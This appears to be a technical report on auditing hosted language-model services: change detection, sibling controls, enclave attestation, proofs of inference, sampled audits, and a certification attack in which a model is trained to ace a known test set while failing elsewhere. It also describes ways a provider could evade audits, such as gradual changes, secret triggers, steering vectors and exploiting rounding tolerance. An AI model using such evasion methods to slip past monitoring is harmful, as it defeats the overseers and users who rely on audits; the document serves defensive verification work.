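Here b and b′ are the old and new scores, φ is the network's output, and ε is the amount of change the regulator will tolerate. The regulator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false positive rate.

In experiments with no tolerance, the researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test caught even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. But the test can only detect changes that affect the chosen score. A service that leaks secrets through its word choice, or writes worse code for certain customers, could have the same toxicity scores as before.

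The number of stored replies also limits what later tests can detect. With 1,000 stored answers to one yes-or-no question, a later test has less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap smaller than about 0.044 (2.8 × 0.5/√1,000), however many new requests the auditor sends. Detecting a gap of 0.01 that reliably requires at least 19,600 stored answers, so the auditor must decide during the audit how small a change later tests should detect.

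The provider could also recognise the stored prompts when the auditor sends them again, because they passed through its servers. To make this harder, the auditor can collect replies to a large pool of ordinary prompts and resend each only once, but this requires more work while access lasts.

A cooperating provider can give the auditor access to each model once, before deployment, which is more useful than old replies. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the auditor uses this access to train a small add-on that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words. Later, the auditor counts those words in a published summary. If honest summaries of that length contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, a summary with only 20 is five standard deviations below average.

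This lets the auditor check prompts that nobody chose in advance. But the check covers only the summary, so a provider could use the approved model to write summaries and a different one to write answers. The method also defines a model's identity by its family and size, so it is not designed to verify the rest of the inference code.

### Tracking one endpoint over time

Change tracking is cheap enough to run continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* checked 189 endpoints every hour, for more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes. An outsider who detects a change may not learn what it was. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

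The study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. But the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and compared each 24-hour window with the one next to it, so a provider could avoid detection by making a change gradually over several weeks.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text a model returns. Log-probabilities were available from only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change to the model can then turn an even split between the two tokens into a clear preference for one.

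| Temperature | Share of the first token when tied | Share after its logit rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

To find border inputs, the method sends each of many one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks need only three answers per prompt. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

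The method can fail on services that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible word may come long after the first generated token. It also needs control over the temperature, and Desyatirikov reports that the current generation of Claude doesn't accept sampling settings. Many endpoints behaved differently at temperature zero than just above it, possibly because they use special code for zero. If so, an auditor testing at zero would be monitoring code that other customers may not use.

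Leshin and colleagues use ordinary sampling and 800 short requests per check. In controlled trials, their monitor detected a new model, inference engine or quantised copy at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. On commercial services hosting Kimi K2, one alert coincided with a switch to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The host, Parasail, confirmed the switch, so it would have been wrong to treat the alert as proof of tampering.

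After each alert, the monitor replaces its baseline with the newest outputs. That suits customers who want to know about the next change, but an auditor who does this will treat an altered service as normal from then on. The auditor should keep the original samples and compare new outputs with both those samples and the current baseline.

### Siblings and surrogates

The Claude audit shows that sibling models are useful but not enough. Haiku exposed a flaw in the two-line test that no local model had revealed. But siblings also differ for innocent reasons. In September, Haiku miscopied the forty-digit number in 55% of its replies and Fable in 0.3%, so the two models were often choosing a fruit after different contexts.

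A sibling model also stops being a control if the provider alters it too. An auditor who had begun in November would have found Fable and Sonnet 5 behaving alike and might have dismissed the shift as a trait of the model family. Desyatirikov avoided this mistake because the September results were on file, and these stored outputs from the same model turned out to be the better control.

Surrogate models allow controlled experiments because the auditor decides whether the alteration is present. They are most useful for finding flaws in a test. Experiments on the local Qwen models revealed false positives, minimum detectable strengths and a way for an active watermark to escape detection, but could not establish how Claude's sampler works. An auditor who builds only the standard SynthID code as a surrogate will conclude that the published test works very well.

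### Anthropic's internal check in April 2026

The developer can make comparisons that outsiders can't. In its post on the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could "immediately confirm" that its API and inference layer were unaffected. Its engineers also removed lines from a system prompt to measure each line's effect, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The statement is plausible, and Anthropic had the code, the logs and the ability to undo changes one at a time. But its post doesn't describe how it checked the inference layer. Even with this access, Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Its cause involved the product, the API and the model's reasoning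 feature together.

Anthropic later asked its Opus 4.7 model to review the faulty code changes, and the model found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories. An outside auditor with only API access could not repeat that review or verify the statement about the inference layer.

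## Replacing the missing reference with hardware evidence, proofs or inside access

An auditor who can't run the reference implementation needs more from the developer than outputs. The developer can provide signed evidence from its hardware about which code ran, prove mathematically that a reply came from the specified calculation, or let an evaluator run the reference implementation on the developer's machines. These methods differ in cost and in whom the auditor still has to trust.

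Most of these methods begin with a commitment. The developer publishes a short string computed from the weights, such as a hash, and can't later find different weights that give the same string. A hiding commitment also mixes in random numbers, so outsiders can't use it to test guesses about the weights.

### Signed evidence from the hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. When the enclave starts, a security chip hashes the firmware and the software image it loads, then signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the chip vendor's public key.

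Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestations to connect an audit with a user's later conversation:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation that covers both.
2. The developer checks the attestation and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor sends the test code and test data in the same way, so neither side sees the other's material.
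3. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When the developer later serves the model, a new enclave fetches that statement, hashes the weights it receives, and stops if the hash is different.
5. The user sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with an attestation that covers the weights' hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

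The user's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the log, without needing reference outputs. The hashes also cover code that no test prompt has reached, including a trigger that responds to one input in a billion.

But a hash only identifies the code. If the public image contains the trigger, every attestation will still be valid, so somebody has to read the source code, rebuild the image from it and confirm that the hash matches. Attestation would also have missed Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, because the servers were running the software the company had meant to load. The user also has to require an attestation for every reply, because otherwise the provider could send some requests to an ordinary server.

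The scheme is weaker for auditing inference code because it lets the developer deploy a different implementation from the one audited. Large models may not fit in an enclave, so the developer can use an enclave to produce a compressed copy and attest that it came from the full model, then submit only the copy for audit. The developer can then deploy the full model based on the copy's score. In the researchers' tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit copy on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

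The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the GPU. The paper's introduction gives two overheads that multiply to this figure. Running in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running on the same processor unprotected, which in turn cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. Not using a GPU therefore raised the cost by a much larger factor than the enclave did.

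Some GPUs now have their own enclaves. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100, well below the factor of five that Schnabl and colleagues expected. Model size is the harder problem, because a model with a trillion weights would need an enclave spanning several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that this was not supported. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPU enclaves as still emerging, with inconsistent support across different kinds of AI chip, and says that extending protection over many connected chips remains difficult. A company such as Anthropic, which serves its models on three families of chips, could at present attest to only part of its traffic.

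*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. The design is meant to keep users' data and the model's weights secret. An outsider could use the same mechanism to check which code is running, but only if Anthropic also published the code's hashes and enough source code to explain them.

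Attestation moves the auditor's trust from the developer to the chip maker, which controls the signing keys. In the prototype, Amazon both made the chip and ran the cloud. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by watching how they use shared hardware, interfered with enclaves while they were running, and tricked processors into treating two memory addresses as one. Because an attestation lists the software version, users can refuse versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the protocol on several vendors' enclaves, so that each party can choose which one to trust. That makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely, since breaking any one enclave would expose the weights.

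### Recomputing part of a recorded calculation

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, avoids the size problem by running the model on ordinary GPUs and using an enclave only to check small pieces of the computation afterwards. It covers both fine-tuning (further training for a particular customer) and inference.

The provider first publishes a hash of the model. For each request, it divides the model's layers into consecutive blocks, saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks, and sends the client hashes of those activations. The client can later choose any block to check. An enclave on an ordinary processor loads that block's weights and recorded input, confirms that they match the hashes, recomputes the block and compares the result with the recorded output. The weights never leave the provider's machines, and only one block has to fit in the enclave. Each block's output is the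 next block's input, so checking every block checks the whole forward pass.

The provider has to send the hashes before it learns which block the client will check. Suppose a model has eight blocks and a subverted server adds a steering vector inside one of them. Checking one random block of an altered reply has a one-in-eight chance of catching the change, and checking 23 altered replies this way has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the server alters only 1% of replies, the client needs about 2,400 checks for the same chance.

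The enclave's arithmetic differs slightly from the GPU's, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit that tolerance. They searched for the smallest changes to the recorded activations that would alter the model's output and compared them with ordinary rounding error. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, many of the successful changes were about as small as the rounding error, so no threshold could have caught them without also flagging many honest runs. With the 32-bit format float32, the rounding error was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and stayed well below even the smallest successful change. Jin and colleagues therefore treat float32 as the minimum for checking inference.

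They add that the attack would be hard to carry out on live traffic, because a server has little time to run the optimisation that finds the right change. They are right not to rely on this argument, since an attacker who already knows the trigger prompt could do the optimisation in advance.

Standard GPUs support float32, but requiring it doubles the memory that 16-bit weights need and gives up the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Reproducing the GPU's rounding exactly, as Cankaya did for one small model, would remove the tolerance without changing the served precision, but the emulation is slow. Recording also takes time. It lengthened training by 11% to 28%, depending on block size, in fine-tuning runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

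The client still has to trust the enclave and its vendor. The recomputation also covers only the model's layers, so checking which token the sampler picked would require the seed.

### What a proof of inference establishes

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip vendor. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines the statement to be proved as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, r the sampling seed, W the weights fixed by a published commitment, F the specified calculation and y the reply. The auditor checks the proof without having the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

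Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. To check the claim, the auditor picks a random column of numbers, say (1, 1), and applies the two original matrices to it in turn. The second matrix turns the column into (11, 15), and the first turns that into (41, 93). The claimed product turns (1, 1) into (41, 94), so the claim is false.

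A column whose second number was 0 would have missed this error. If the auditor draws each number from about two billion values, a 0 comes up there about once in two billion tries. For large matrices, multiplying by a single column takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices together. Modern proof systems extend this kind of random check to the entire forward pass. Their random numbers come from hashing the provider's earlier messages, so the provider can't choose numbers that would hide an error.

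The method needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the usual floating-point model with one that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step. The proof works with remainders after division by a prime close to 2^31, which makes it fast but can make false equations appear true. With the prime 7, for example, 3 + 4 = 0 would pass, because 7 divided by 7 leaves no remainder. The system therefore has to show that every number in the calculation is too small for this to happen.

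Proving times have fallen a long way since 2024. These are the figures Solberg gives:

| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds on an A100 | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 seconds on an H100 | Yes |
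| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | No |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a newer chip. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. It is 135 mebibytes, and an auditor can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply with Sable's own engine, and about 90 times as long as with a fast 8-bit engine. At those rates, a provider that proved one random request in 1,000 would increase its computing by roughly 4% to 9%.

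Switching to integers also changes the model. The integer version of Qwen2.5 ranked the same token as most likely as the 16-bit original did at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Its scores on standard tests fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 81.8% on general knowledge and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics. But the proofs would be about the integer version, so an audit has to cover that version and not just the 16-bit original.

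Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampled tokens and where the model stops. The seed depends on a number the client supplies, so the provider can't try seeds until one gives the text it wants. The main drawback is that each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely, which limits the system to models whose weights are already public.

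FlashProve, which Anthropic built, has the opposite strengths. It hides the weights of a much larger model, but by default each proof covers only the single most likely next token after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Neither mode checks the sampling, so an auditor could not use FlashProve to catch a subverted sampler. A reply that the provider had cut short would also pass.

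One FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches before it no longer guarantees secrecy. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes this limit by masking the weights with fresh random numbers in every proof. It also saves work by not reading the experts that a prompt doesn't activate.

With any of these systems, the auditor has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof-checking language Lean, but only tested its implementation. Somebody also has to confirm that the committed weights are the ones the auditor examined. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published file, but for a closed model the auditor would have to make the commitment part of the audit.

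### Proving a few random replies

A provider that cheats to save money has to do it often, so an auditor can catch it by checking a small random sample. Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to use this idea and to work with ordinary floating-point inference.

The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. With every reply, it sends a commitment to the logits it used, or just to the top-ranked tokens, which takes about one kilobyte of storage per token. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After a reply arrives, the auditor reveals who they are and asks for a proof. By then, the provider can no longer change what it committed to.

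To make the proof, the provider runs the full-precision model over the original reply, as in Token-DiFR, and forces it to use the same experts as the original run. The proof measures the distance between the committed and full-precision probabilities at each position, and the auditor receives the distribution of these distances, called the logit distance distribution. The proof also shows that the tokens follow from the committed logits and that the provider billed for the right number of them.

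Honest rounding rarely produces a large distance. This table shows how often the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities exceeded 0.1:

| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit run | 8-bit run | Smaller model substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

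The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens have large distances. With the threshold set to flag fewer than one honest reply in 100,000, the test caught 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit replies and at least 42% of replies from a smaller model.

A test that catches only 1% of cheating replies is enough if the auditor checks many replies. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, each audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. To protect honest providers from false alarms, the researchers would allow up to three flags in 3,000 daily audits. An honest provider would then fail on fewer than one day in ten million, while the cheating provider would fail on about one day in three and almost certainly at least once within a month.

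The false positive rate in this calculation is an extrapolation. The researchers had only a few thousand honest replies, and the test flagged none of them, so they estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the largest distances. An auditor should confirm the estimate on far more honest traffic before accusing anyone.

Storing the logits and sending the commitments reduced the provider's throughput by 1% or less. According to the paper's abstract, detection doesn't require trusted hardware, but the prototype's "proof" is a rerun inside an Intel enclave, which took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 reruns would take only as long as 0.1% to 0.3% of its traffic. The prototype shows that the statistics work, but its users have to trust Intel. Replacing the enclave with a cryptographic proof would require doing the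 full-precision rerun in exact arithmetic.

IMMACULATE is poorly suited to detecting subversion, and Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude much of it. They assume a provider that wants to save money, misbehaves on at least 10% of requests and never does anything that raises its costs. If an attacker altered one reply in a million, the same formula would require about 300 million audits. In the published algorithm the server draws the seed, so an attacker could also search for a convenient one and then commit to correctly computed logits.

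### Splitting the work with the developer

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts the time needed for a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few steps of the calculation. The provider records and hashes every activation, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. After publishing that hash, the provider can reveal any activation along with the few hashes needed to show that it belongs to the record. The provider commits to the weights in a similar way.

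The auditor picks one value in the model's output at random and asks for the activations one layer earlier and the weights connecting them to that value. If the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2 and the activations are 2, 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum should be 1. The auditor puts this sum through the layer's fixed formula to check the value, then picks one of the earlier activations at random and repeats the check, continuing until the path reaches the prompt. A single check at a random place works less well because, in the researchers' experiments, the differences between models showed up mainly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

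In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the protocol caught every substitution of a clearly different model. Several attempts to forge a convincing record also failed. But the researchers prove security only against a provider that runs a different model, assuming that models with very different outputs also have very different activations. They leave security against a fully malicious provider as an open problem for language models, because small changes to the output can make the chance of detection very low. For example, if the path passes through one random value per layer, it will miss a change to a single value in a layer of 4,096 values 4,095 times out of 4,096. The checks also reveal some of the weights, so the current protocol suits open models better than closed ones.

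Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two providers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, the providers compare records at the midpoint of the calculation, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and repeat this until they reach a single step. Finding the disputed step among a trillion takes about 40 halvings, and the auditor recomputes only that step. This could settle a dispute between two hosts of an open model, but two hosts of a proprietary model would both depend on the same developer.

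*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how a developer can prove a statistic about many replies, such as the share that are harmful, rather than how the model calculated one reply. To detect an error of size g in that share without help, an auditor needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations. With the developer's help, the auditor needs only on the order of 1/g, but the developer still does on the order of 1/g².

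In a simple version, the saving comes from re-evaluating only a sample of the developer's results. Suppose g is 0.01. The auditor chooses about 10,000 random prompts, and the developer reports whether each reply was harmful. To move the average by 0.01, the developer has to lie about at least 1% of the replies. The auditor re-evaluates 300 of the prompts, also chosen at random, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one lie.

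The saving applies to running the model and judging its replies. The auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² prompts if they must come from real users, but needs only on the order of 1/g if a public program can generate them. In that case, the developer can do its share of the work once for any number of auditors, provided that the random numbers come from a public source, such as a lottery drawn after the developer has fixed the model. However, results on generated prompts may not hold for real users.

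Couteau and colleagues also allow for human judges who disagree, as long as the average disagreement is less than half of g. But they assume that the model stays fixed and that the auditor can query it. The protocol therefore reduces the effort an audit takes, but doesn't show which implementation the public gets later. It could still help an auditor build a stock of reference outputs. The developer would generate 10,000 outputs with published seeds, and an auditor with brief access to the reference would regenerate 300 of them, chosen at random. If all 300 matched, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the stock was false.

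### Running the reference inside the company

An evaluator working on the developer's premises can run the reference directly, which makes nearly every output test described so far available again. The developer has to name one version of the serving software and one set of weights, and keep a log of production requests that it can't edit afterwards. The evaluator builds the software from source, hashes the weights, and replays requests picked at random from the log.

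Inside access needs no new cryptography, and the weights stay on site. It takes staff time and some computing, and it creates a security risk because more people can access the company's most valuable files.

The difficult part is confirming that the machines serving the public run the same code as the machine the evaluator uses. A developer could show the evaluator a server running unaltered code and a log that leaves out the altered replies. A colleague outside the company could reduce this risk by collecting replies through ordinary customer accounts and passing them to the evaluator, who would replay them on the reference using seeds and batch sizes supplied by the developer. If 300 randomly chosen replies all matched, fewer than 1% of replies to accounts like those would probably be altered, though the developer could still treat other customers differently. The evaluator also has to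 trust the company's compilers and build tools, or bring their own.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier labs. It also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Those measures address how dangerous a model is and whether its developer may build a stronger one, not whether customers get the audited implementation. Evaluators could check that only if the law also gave them access to production servers, build records and logs.

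Evaluators would also have to keep up with changes to the software. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. If that includes the serving code, a single reading would soon be out of date. Regularly replaying fresh requests would be more useful than reading the code thoroughly once.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Each of these methods can work as designed and still mislead the auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when a developer uses a zero-knowledge proof to certify a model's accuracy.

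Researchers attacked an auditing procedure in which the auditor reveals a test set, the developer commits to a model, and a proof shows that the committed model scores well on that test set. The developer can later prove that each reply to a customer came from the same model. The procedure lets the developer see the test before finishing the model, so the researchers designed training data that would make a model do well on the known test and badly elsewhere, then trained on it in the normal way. The resulting model could get a certificate for more than 99% accuracy on the test set while scoring below 30% on new examples from the same source. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reveal the trick.

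The cryptography worked. The committed model did score 99%, and customers would have received its answers. But the auditor had assumed that the test score indicated how the model would perform on new data, and the proof didn't cover that assumption. Similar attacks worked against certificates of fairness and of differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data.

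Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and another three would be if the auditor used public test data, which their papers suggest doing. Two of the three that resisted the attack keep checking the model after deployment. The researchers propose making the test data independent of the model and its training data, and prove that a certificate then also holds for new examples, up to a small error. In practice, the developer has to commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data, and the auditor can't reuse data the developer has already seen.

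An audit of inference code can have the same gap. If a developer commits to code that already contains a secret trigger, the developer can truthfully prove that every reply came from that code. A proof that covered only the weights would be equally valid for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even though their safeguards differ. If the provider adds a secret system prompt, the proof also has to include a commitment to that prompt, or the user can't tell what question the model was answering.

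The developer should therefore commit to the complete implementation before the audit begins, including the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and sampler. The auditor can then test that implementation on fresh prompts and accept later attestations or proofs only if they refer to the same commitment. Each software update needs a new commitment, and somebody has to decide whether the change is small enough for the old audit to remain valid.
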